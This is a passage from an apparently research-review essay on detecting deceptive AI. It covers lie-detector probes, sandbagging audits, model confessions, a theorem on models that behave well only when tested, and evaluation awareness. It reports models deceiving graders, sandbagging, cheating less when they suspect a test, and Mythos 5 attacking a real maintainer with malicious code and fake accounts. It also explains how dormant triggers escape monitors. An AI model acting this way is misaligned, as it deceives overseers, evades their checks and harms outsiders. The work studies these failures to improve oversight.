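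Much recent work uses a looser standard. Under the rules of Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest for lie detectors, any statement the model believes to be false counts as a lie. One of the competing teams objects to this in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*. Under such a rule, a model lies even if it explains that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg, which would fool nobody.

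### What outputs can establish

A tester with black-box access can check whether a claim is false and whether the model contradicts it when asked the same question in a neutral setting. The tester can also change who stands to gain from the false claim, sample again, and see whether the model still makes it.

Another model can sometimes guess which questions a suspect model can answer. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer. Three judge models still distinguished the false denials from the true ones, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Since the replies were identical, the judges were probably relying on their own ability to answer the questions. One small judge's ability to answer a question predicted Gemma's with an AUC of about 0.82. This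 works for trivia because models learn from much the same text, but it wouldn't work for information that only the suspect model has.

The other two conditions are claims about internal states, for which outputs give only indirect evidence. A model that answers correctly in a neutral setting can produce the right answer, but it may not have represented its later, false answer as false. And a false claim that benefits someone may just be a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scheme from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Behavioral experiments can help too. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps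 whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it needs to go out, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

### The tool that returned 492

In the case of Claude Opus 4.6 and the rigged code tool, each new kind of evidence changed the verdict.

Opus was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. The system prompt said that the user could not see the tool's output, but it also told Opus to report results accurately. The reply was misleading even though the answer was correct, because the user would naturally assume that the tool had returned 491. Opus might have overlooked the 492, quietly corrected it, or hidden it on purpose. Asking who benefits doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because the user got the right answer. The transcript shows that the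 reply was misleading, but not which explanation is true.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of Opus's activations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than planning to deceive. This makes both an oversight and a planned deception less likely.

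NLA descriptions often leave things out, so the lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence that there was no plan to deceive. The references that did appear are also weak evidence of deception, because the model that writes the descriptions could have inferred it from a mismatch between two numbers.

The attribution graph supported the idea that Opus had computed 491 beforehand. It also showed that the tool's output influenced the answer through an "ends in 92" feature, but the precomputed answer had a stronger influence. This explains why Opus wrote 491 without any aim of misleading the user. Given this evidence, Opus most likely relied on its own arithmetic over the tool's output and failed to say so.

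However, the reply was misleading because Opus didn't mention that the tool disagreed, and a graph of why it wrote 491 rather than 492 can't explain that omission. One could test the omission by running the same problem with a system prompt saying that the user can see the tool's output. If Opus then disclosed the conflict, this would suggest that its silence in the original case depended on the user being unable to find out. On the published evidence, the reply meets the first condition for deception and perhaps the second, but there is no good evidence that it meets the third.

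It isn't obvious what evidence of deception would look like in a graph of a model's computation. The graph's features stand for things like the last digits of a number, and no single feature amounts to "trying to mislead". *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues more generally that researchers who want to use interpretability against strategic deception must first work out how intentional descriptions, such as "it deceives", relate to algorithmic ones.

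A case from the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, looks worse. The instructions for a task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it had not. This false claim could have earned the model a better grade. The NLA descriptions described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The outputs alone are strong evidence of deception, and the descriptions add a motive. However, the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of a reward used Opus and a much simpler task, so its results may not carry over to this case.

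### Linear probes

Nobody can draw and interpret a graph for every reply a model gives, so researchers have looked for cheaper detectors. A linear probe calculates a score from an activation a:

score = w · a + b

A deception probe scores an activation by multiplying each number in it by a weight from a list w, adding up the results and adding a constant b. To train the best-known deception probe, published by Goldowsky-Dill and others in 2025, researchers give a model the same factual sentences after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. They then choose w and b so that the scores separate the two sets of activations. They judge a new reply by the average score of its tokens.

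A probe also needs a threshold above which a reply counts as deceptive. Researchers usually run the probe on ordinary, presumably honest replies and set the threshold so that only 1 percent of them score above it. Even with this 1 percent false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when deception is rare. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 96 of the 100 will also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real.

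The 2025 probe seemed to catch at least 96 percent of deceptive replies in a role-play test, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reproduced this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens rather than whole replies. With the threshold set as intended, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

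### Examples known to be deceptive

A more basic problem is finding lies to test a detector on. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give three reasons why apparent examples may not be deception. The first is that the behavior may be a reflex, and the second is that the model may be role-playing. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and professional calm, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

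The third reason is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to represent itself as Qwen, it wasn't lying.

Labels of deception are unreliable. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by asking models questions neutrally and then under pressure. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information about each case.

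Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built the strongest 2026 benchmark for telling deception from error. In one half, prompts tell or pressure 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they know. The other half uses 13 model organisms, made by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen to lie. One of them assumes its user is female and chooses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does and then denies it.

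The researchers discarded these models' responses if the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected answers to new kinds of questions. For the gender models based on the newer Qwen, it did in 78 percent of cases. Many earlier model organisms, including those in AuditBench, lack such evidence, so their denials may have been reflexes.

The table compares results on the prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

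| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The 2025 probe still tended to score trained lies above honest answers, but few of the lies scored above the threshold. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5 percent of the lies. It also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie in either form. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

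A judge model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected for beliefs that appear in the chain of thought, which gave that judge an advantage. They recognize that the problem is circular, because to prove that a model is lying they have to prove what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Any benchmark built this way leaves out the lies that nobody can yet detect.

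### What a probe responds to

Even a probe that separates lies from honest answers may be responding to something else that differs between them. In the 2025 probe's training data, for instance, the instruction changes whenever the label does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the sun goes around the earth. When true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, their copy of the 2025 probe had an AUC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

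Another of their tests shows what may have gone wrong. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One reply, (13), is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and the other, [11], follows the rule but is wrong. The 2025 probe had an AUC of 0.17 on such pairs, meaning that it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because it had learned to detect disobedience as much as dishonesty.

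Better training data helps. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model had been told to answer falsely, so the truthful answer was the disobedient one. The probe scored 0.98 on the characters and got perfect scores on the tests for disobedience and two other confusions, though they had designed its training with those confusions in mind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise reports that probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts succeeded where probes trained only on compliant ones scored near zero. These results suggest that the activations often contain the relevant information and that the earlier probes had learned the wrong direction. But the new probe flags any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, including an actor's lines, so it detects falsehood rather than an intention to mislead.

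A probe reads activations, so even a very accurate one detects a state without explaining it. In the rigged-tool case, a high probe score at the answer would have added little to the NLA's references to deception and could not have shown that Opus had precomputed 491.

White-box access also gave only a small advantage in the July 2026 contest. On the validation data, EleutherAI's best method using only outputs had an average AUC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised it to 0.945. Every linear probe the team tested afterward ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. However, most of the contest's lies were about facts that a judge could check. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that monitoring outputs has structural limits, and these would matter most for lies that no fact-check can catch.

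### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also mislead by doing badly on purpose, which is usually called sandbagging. If it hides a dangerous ability during testing, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which describes a game about detecting this. One team trained ten models, five for a trial round and five for a harder final. Some sandbagged on certain tests, and the others were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

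- **Output-based methods.** Reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked in the trial, where the investigators missed one underperforming model. In the final, these methods made harmless models look suspicious and missed a model that was underperforming.
- **Internal methods.** Deception probes correctly pointed to one underperforming model across many tests. They also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the investigators found the scores hard to interpret and calibrate.
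- **Training-based methods.** Training a model briefly on correct answers to the test in question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

Before the investigators could use training, they classified one of the final five models correctly and flagged all three harmless models. Once they could use it, they classified two of the five correctly. Ten models and one team are too few to give reliable error rates for any method, but the game does show that fixing underperformance can be easier than diagnosing it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether its earlier failures were deliberate.

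These models also may not have been deceiving anyone. Their makers directly trained them to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have no robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. A probe for deceptive intent could fail on such a model because the model has no such intent. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might be easier to catch, or it might resist the training that worked here.

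### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out whether a model lied is to ask it. Hopkins and colleagues found that this works surprisingly well for large models. Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while smaller models did little better than chance. But models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?" If models had special access to their own lies, one would expect them to do better on the second question.

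Training didn't produce a general lie detector either. When Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer the question correctly, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

One possible reason is that a model may have no access to why it did something. In one experiment, Hopkins and colleagues used earlier examples to teach a model that a star marks the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When they then put the star on a wrong option, the model chose it and justified the choice with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. They labeled this a lie, but point out that the part of the computation that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. In that case the explanation is confabulation, and asking the model whether it lied can't produce a reliable answer.

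When the model has the information, training it to be honest can help a great deal. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. Next, they gave it long tasks with a second goal in the system prompt, such as sending the user a suspicious link, and told it to keep that goal confidential. Afterward they asked whether it had hidden goals.

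They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of confessions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden goals confessed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model never reported its hidden goal, so its F1 was 0. The retrained model scored 0.98, and it reported a hidden goal in at most 1 percent of the conversations where it had none. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task. This is impressive, given that the training never mentioned goals. But the goal was in the prompt, and a model may not have the same access to an objective it acquired in training, like that of the model that exploits its grader's errors.

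Training shapes a model's confessions as it shapes any other output, so a model can learn to confess as readily as to deny. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four of the hidden behaviors they had planted in other models, it falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers. Self-reports can be useful evidence without any mechanistic account if researchers measure their error rates on models whose goals are known. But those rates apply to the kinds of goals and questions tested, and a model that hides a different kind of goal may answer differently.

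## Can behavior alone expose a model that acts well only when tested?

If a model can tell when someone is testing it, good results on any measure may show only how it acts in tests, and running more tests may not help. A confession is also an output, so a model could confess truthfully in tests and lie everywhere else.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a theorem. The argument has four premises:

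1. Tests are finite, so an evaluator sees the model act in only some of the situations it could meet.
2. The model can tell tests from real use, because something in its input, such as the wording of a system prompt, is correlated with being tested.
3. The model can act on the difference, behaving one way when it gets that cue and another way when it doesn't.
4. The evaluator sees only outputs.

Let h be a conversation so far, z the cue, and π(a | h, z) the probability that the model's next action is a. Now take a safe model π and an unsafe model π′ that agree wherever the tests reach:

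π(a | h, z) = π′(a | h, z) for every h and z that can occur in a test

Every possible record of the tests then has the same probability under both models. In terms of Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds between them by exactly 1, however long it is. Santos-Grueiro's name for all the models that a set of tests E can't tell apart from a given model M is the indistinguishability set:

S(E, M) = all models M′ such that P(D | M′) = P(D | M) for every test record D

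A model that acts well only when tested can get the same perfect score as a safe model. The score therefore doesn't show which kind of model was tested, and more tests of the same kind don't rule out either one.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, one of which is that such a pair of models exists. New tests drawn at random could expose the network that had memorized its training pairs, but a model that responds to the cue behaves well on every new test that contains the cue.

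In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two illustrations, simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. Guardrails always line the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. In tests, a robust agent failed in 0.009 percent of runs, and an agent that takes shortcuts when guardrails are scarce failed in 0.008 percent. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.4 percent.

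The second is a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when the system prompt announces an evaluation and "comply" when it announces deployment. It did so every time on new user prompts. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 trials. In most of the others it gave no valid label, and it wrote "comply" only once overall. So a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something wrong with the model, but would hardly ever have seen its hidden behavior.

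The theorem doesn't rule out finding failures through testing. It also doesn't imply that a well-behaved model is probably deceptive, because it doesn't establish how likely the unsafe members of the set are. A model with no hidden aim may also depend on a cue if it learned to rely on the format of its tests.

One could object that training favors simple solutions, and that behaving well everywhere is simpler than behaving well only when tested. Santos-Grueiro answers that the switch was easy to train. This only partly answers the objection, because the training rewarded the switch directly, which ordinary training wouldn't do on purpose.

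### When recognition is imperfect

The second premise is a matter of degree. Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how far a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest possible difference between how often the model does something in tests and how often it does it in use. I is the information, in nats, that the cue gives about whether the model is in a test or in use. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common and the cue identifies them correctly 60 percent of the time. I is then about 0.020, so V is at most 0.20. This means a failure that never occurs in tests could occur in up to 20 percent of real conversations. Lowering this limit to 1 percent would require tests realistic enough that the cue is right at most 50.5 percent of the time.

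That is a demanding standard, but a model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use also risks exposing itself. Suppose it misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and mistakes 1 percent of tests for real use. The chance of misconduct on any one test is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.001. The chance of at least one case in 1,000 independent tests is

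1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tests on average, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in 3,000 tests is about 95 percent, in line with the 3/n rule for rare failures. So behavior alone can expose such a model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use and misbehaves will differ from the safe model on some tests.

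The calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that the model recognizes test suites by their style and mistakes only 1 whole suite in 100 for real use. A thousand tests from a single suite would then catch the model only about 1 percent of the time. Ten tests from each of 100 suites would catch it far more often, so variety matters more than the number of tests.

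Models may also be best at recognizing tests in the scenarios where recognition most undermines the results. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral suite. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy or discovering unethical conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also warns that a capable model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the institute's own tests might not catch. Such a model would also misbehave less often in real use, but it might do so when the stakes are highest.

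### Do models act on the difference?

There is evidence for the second and third premises. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI lab. The models could distinguish evaluation from deployment, though some raised the question unprompted more often than others.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. The task was a honeypot, meaning it contained a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent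 with it.

This result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but other observations fit it. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models across a larger set of honeypots, yet it exploited the flaws in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. It also seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Claude Opus 5.5. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model that is better at spotting traps but not much more honest.

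This is an ordinary counterfactual experiment. A tester can easily make a model more suspicious, but the tester needs to know how it acts when it isn't suspicious at all. That is harder to arrange, because a line insisting that a situation is real may only make it look more like a test.

### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't state

Knowing whether the model recognized a test would help us judge whether to trust the result. Searching the chain of thought finds only the cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without writing so.

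The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and another model graded the NLA's description of each token. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. As a control, they ran the same procedure on 50 internal coding sessions and flagged two (4 percent), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

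Awareness of being tested exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never stated that it was being tested. In one test, a model is told that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail Kyle and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

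Nobody can observe what Opus represented about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. First they steered the model by taking the difference between its activations on a prompt saying it is being tested and on a matched control prompt, then adding or subtracting this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them. Then they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab and wanted help with the result. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

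The steering check is weaker than the realism check. If researchers inject a "testing" direction and the NLA's description then mentions testing, the tool works as a detector, but this doesn't show that the idea ever arises in Opus without steering. The realism check avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. The NLA might still be describing an exam-like format rather than a suspicion of being tested, though the grader had instructions to distinguish the two. I would not rely on any single description, but the overall pattern is decent evidence that the readings track something real.

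The readings aren't calibrated, so a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that Opus thinks there is a 20 percent chance it's being tested. The rule of flagging a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test is arbitrary and has a large effect on the rate. If 1 percent of descriptions mention a test, independently of one another, reading 50 per transcript flags about 39 percent of transcripts, while reading ten flags about 10 percent. The method can also miss suspicion that Opus states openly. On the blackmail test, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because the statement takes up a small part of a long answer. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only to compare one test or condition with another.

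### Turning the suspicion down

Steering can also change the conditions of a test. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, researchers subtracted the "testing" direction at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even before steering. On the other three, its stated awareness and the NLA readings fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

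This targets the second premise by intervening inside the model. If the model starts to misbehave as its awareness of being tested fades, its earlier good behavior depended on that awareness. If its behavior doesn't change, that is some reassurance, but the steering may have removed one representation of being tested and left another, or pushed the model into a state that never occurs in real use. In either case, a developer needs to know the rate of misconduct at each steering strength.

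Neither a drop in a model's awareness of being tested nor a high awareness score shows how much that awareness changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The objection seems fair, because the readings come from tools that did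 poorly at identifying causes when Karvonen and colleagues could check them. That makes a reported connection to a choice a weak substitute for an experiment.

### Replaying an attack

Sometimes a model mistakes real use for a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

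Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this belief explains the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. For each number of edits they tried, they ran the model 25 times from the edited summary, for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they stopped and asked it about the maintainer.

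After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. The belief looks more like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and the model's arguments support this interpretation. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign of a planted target in 90 percent of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid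 argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

All of this evidence is behavioral, if the chain of thought counts as behavior, and it reveals a good deal. A questionnaire would have been misleading, since the model gave the right answers in conditions where it did the wrong thing. The replays can't establish what Mythos 5 represented about the maintainer while it was attacking, because the answers came from separate runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

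They then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Here the indistinguishability set is a practical problem, because a better-aligned model and one better at recognizing tests would produce much the same results.

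Asking the models afterward doesn't settle how much they suspected at the time. When Mythos 5 was asked an open question about the purpose of the scenarios, 45 percent of its answers identified them as at least partly a test of alignment, compared with 2 percent of its reasoning during the task. It may have suspected a test without writing that down, or the question may have led it to put the clues together for the first time.

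The replays also show that "awareness" covers two suspicions with opposite effects. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in real use. A model that thinks the people and systems around it are fake may behave worse, because it sees no harm in attacking them. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs but stated in 89 percent that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is hard to interpret. Such cases still matter, because models also suspect simulations during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic showed a model doing so, which would be about 7,600 times in a million real tasks.

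### Comparing tests with real use

Real use is the only setting that testers don't have to simulate. If a model behaves differently there than in tests, comparing transcripts from both should reveal the difference. A proposer and a verifier could search for it without anyone having to guess it in advance. Users ask for different things than testers do, so the comparison has to match the tasks, for example by rerunning the opening of real conversations as tests.

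Suppose a model falsely claims to have checked its work in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations and never in tests. A proposer that reads 20 real transcripts has only a 2 percent chance of seeing a case. If someone already knows what to count and checks 10,000 transcripts of each kind, they would expect about ten cases in the real conversations and none in the tests. That would be clear evidence of a difference, because if the true rates were equal, all ten cases would come from real conversations only once in 1,024 tries. But by then a service with a million conversations would have had about 1,000 cases. This kind of comparison can detect a difference only after it has occurred, which is acceptable for false claims about checking but useless for a single irreversible act.

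Even behavior that has already happened can take months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other incidents as serious.

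Checking actions before they take effect would avoid the delay, because an attempt alone would expose the model, provided the monitor recognized it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look legitimate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and cites the incidents as the reason. The incidents provided real-world evidence that the earlier tests had not.

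### Mechanisms that stay switched off

Santos-Grueiro concludes that the natural way out is to give up the fourth premise and record activations as well as outputs. Two models that act identically in tests can then be told apart if, for some tested conversation h, their activations s differ:

P(s | h, z, safe model) ≠ P(s | h, z, unsafe model)

This is a condition, not a guarantee, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can exploit it. Internal methods can also be applied to only finitely many inputs, so they help only if the two models differ internally on the inputs someone tried.

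An unsafe model that behaves well because it recognizes a test must recognize it during the test, so its activations should contain some trace of that recognition. But a safe model may recognize the test too, so finding the trace doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. The part that differs between the two models may be active only when they don't recognize a test.

A model that waits for a sign of real use is harder still. Consider a neuron that computes

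output = max(0, x − 100)

where x measures how closely the input resembles some trigger, such as a particular company's internal file names. If x never exceeds 100 in any test, the neuron's output is 0 every time, exactly as if someone had deleted it. Everything the network computes from that output is the same too. An NLA reading later layers, or an attribution graph of parts that affected the answer, would have nothing to find. Nor is a silent part suspicious in itself, since nearly all of a model's features are inactive on any given token.

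Interventions can put a model into internal states that no test input produces, for example by steering it away from awareness that it is being tested. But researchers have to know which direction to steer in, and a direction that lowers the model's suspicion of being tested wouldn't necessarily supply the file names.

### Reading the weights

The weights are there whether or not the neuron is active. Someone who could read them fully would see the threshold of 100, work out which inputs exceed it, and run the model on one. The model would then fail an ordinary test, which would reveal the dormant mechanism. Because weight-level analysis can cover inputs that nobody has tried, it could undermine the first premise.

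This is easy for one neuron, but in a language model the trigger and the response could be spread over many layers, and most of the parts that stay inactive in any set of tests are harmless. An analyst would need to understand what the weights do on untested inputs well enough to identify the dangerous parts.

Existing results fall far short of showing that a large language model has no dormant mechanisms, which a developer would need to establish to rule out a model that acts well only when tested. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees that cover every input, but only for tiny transformers, and the Alignment Research Center's estimates of rare events work only on small untrained networks. Comparing a model's weights with those of its original has helped auditors identify behaviors planted in much larger models, but the comparison only suggests what changed and doesn't show when the change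 takes effect.

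## The dispute over which kind of understanding to pursue

Researchers disagree about whether to keep working toward reading a large model's weights that fully. Hardly anyone wants a line of research to stop, but they disagree about what new researchers should work on and how to tell whether that work is making progress.

### Reverse engineering or measurable tasks

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who trained the weight-sparse models with colleagues at OpenAI, compares testing a model from outside to looking for a bug in a program by printing out values. Each attempt gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same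 way when a model's outward behavior fits several explanations, for example when the model may be secretly working against its developers. Future AI will also probably differ a lot from today's, and a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will fail.

Gao thinks progress toward this goal is measurable. One test replaces a model's activations with guesses based on written explanations and checks whether the model still works. Another removes everything outside a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker ones, on which results have improved. The 26 attention heads in the 2022 circuit for choosing between two names had 64 channels each, or about 1,660 in all. The weight-sparse models handle behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison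 favors the weight-sparse models because Gao's team built them to be simple, but Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. The next target is a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, which could help researchers learn how to do the same for GPT-2. Gao admits that full understanding might not be possible.

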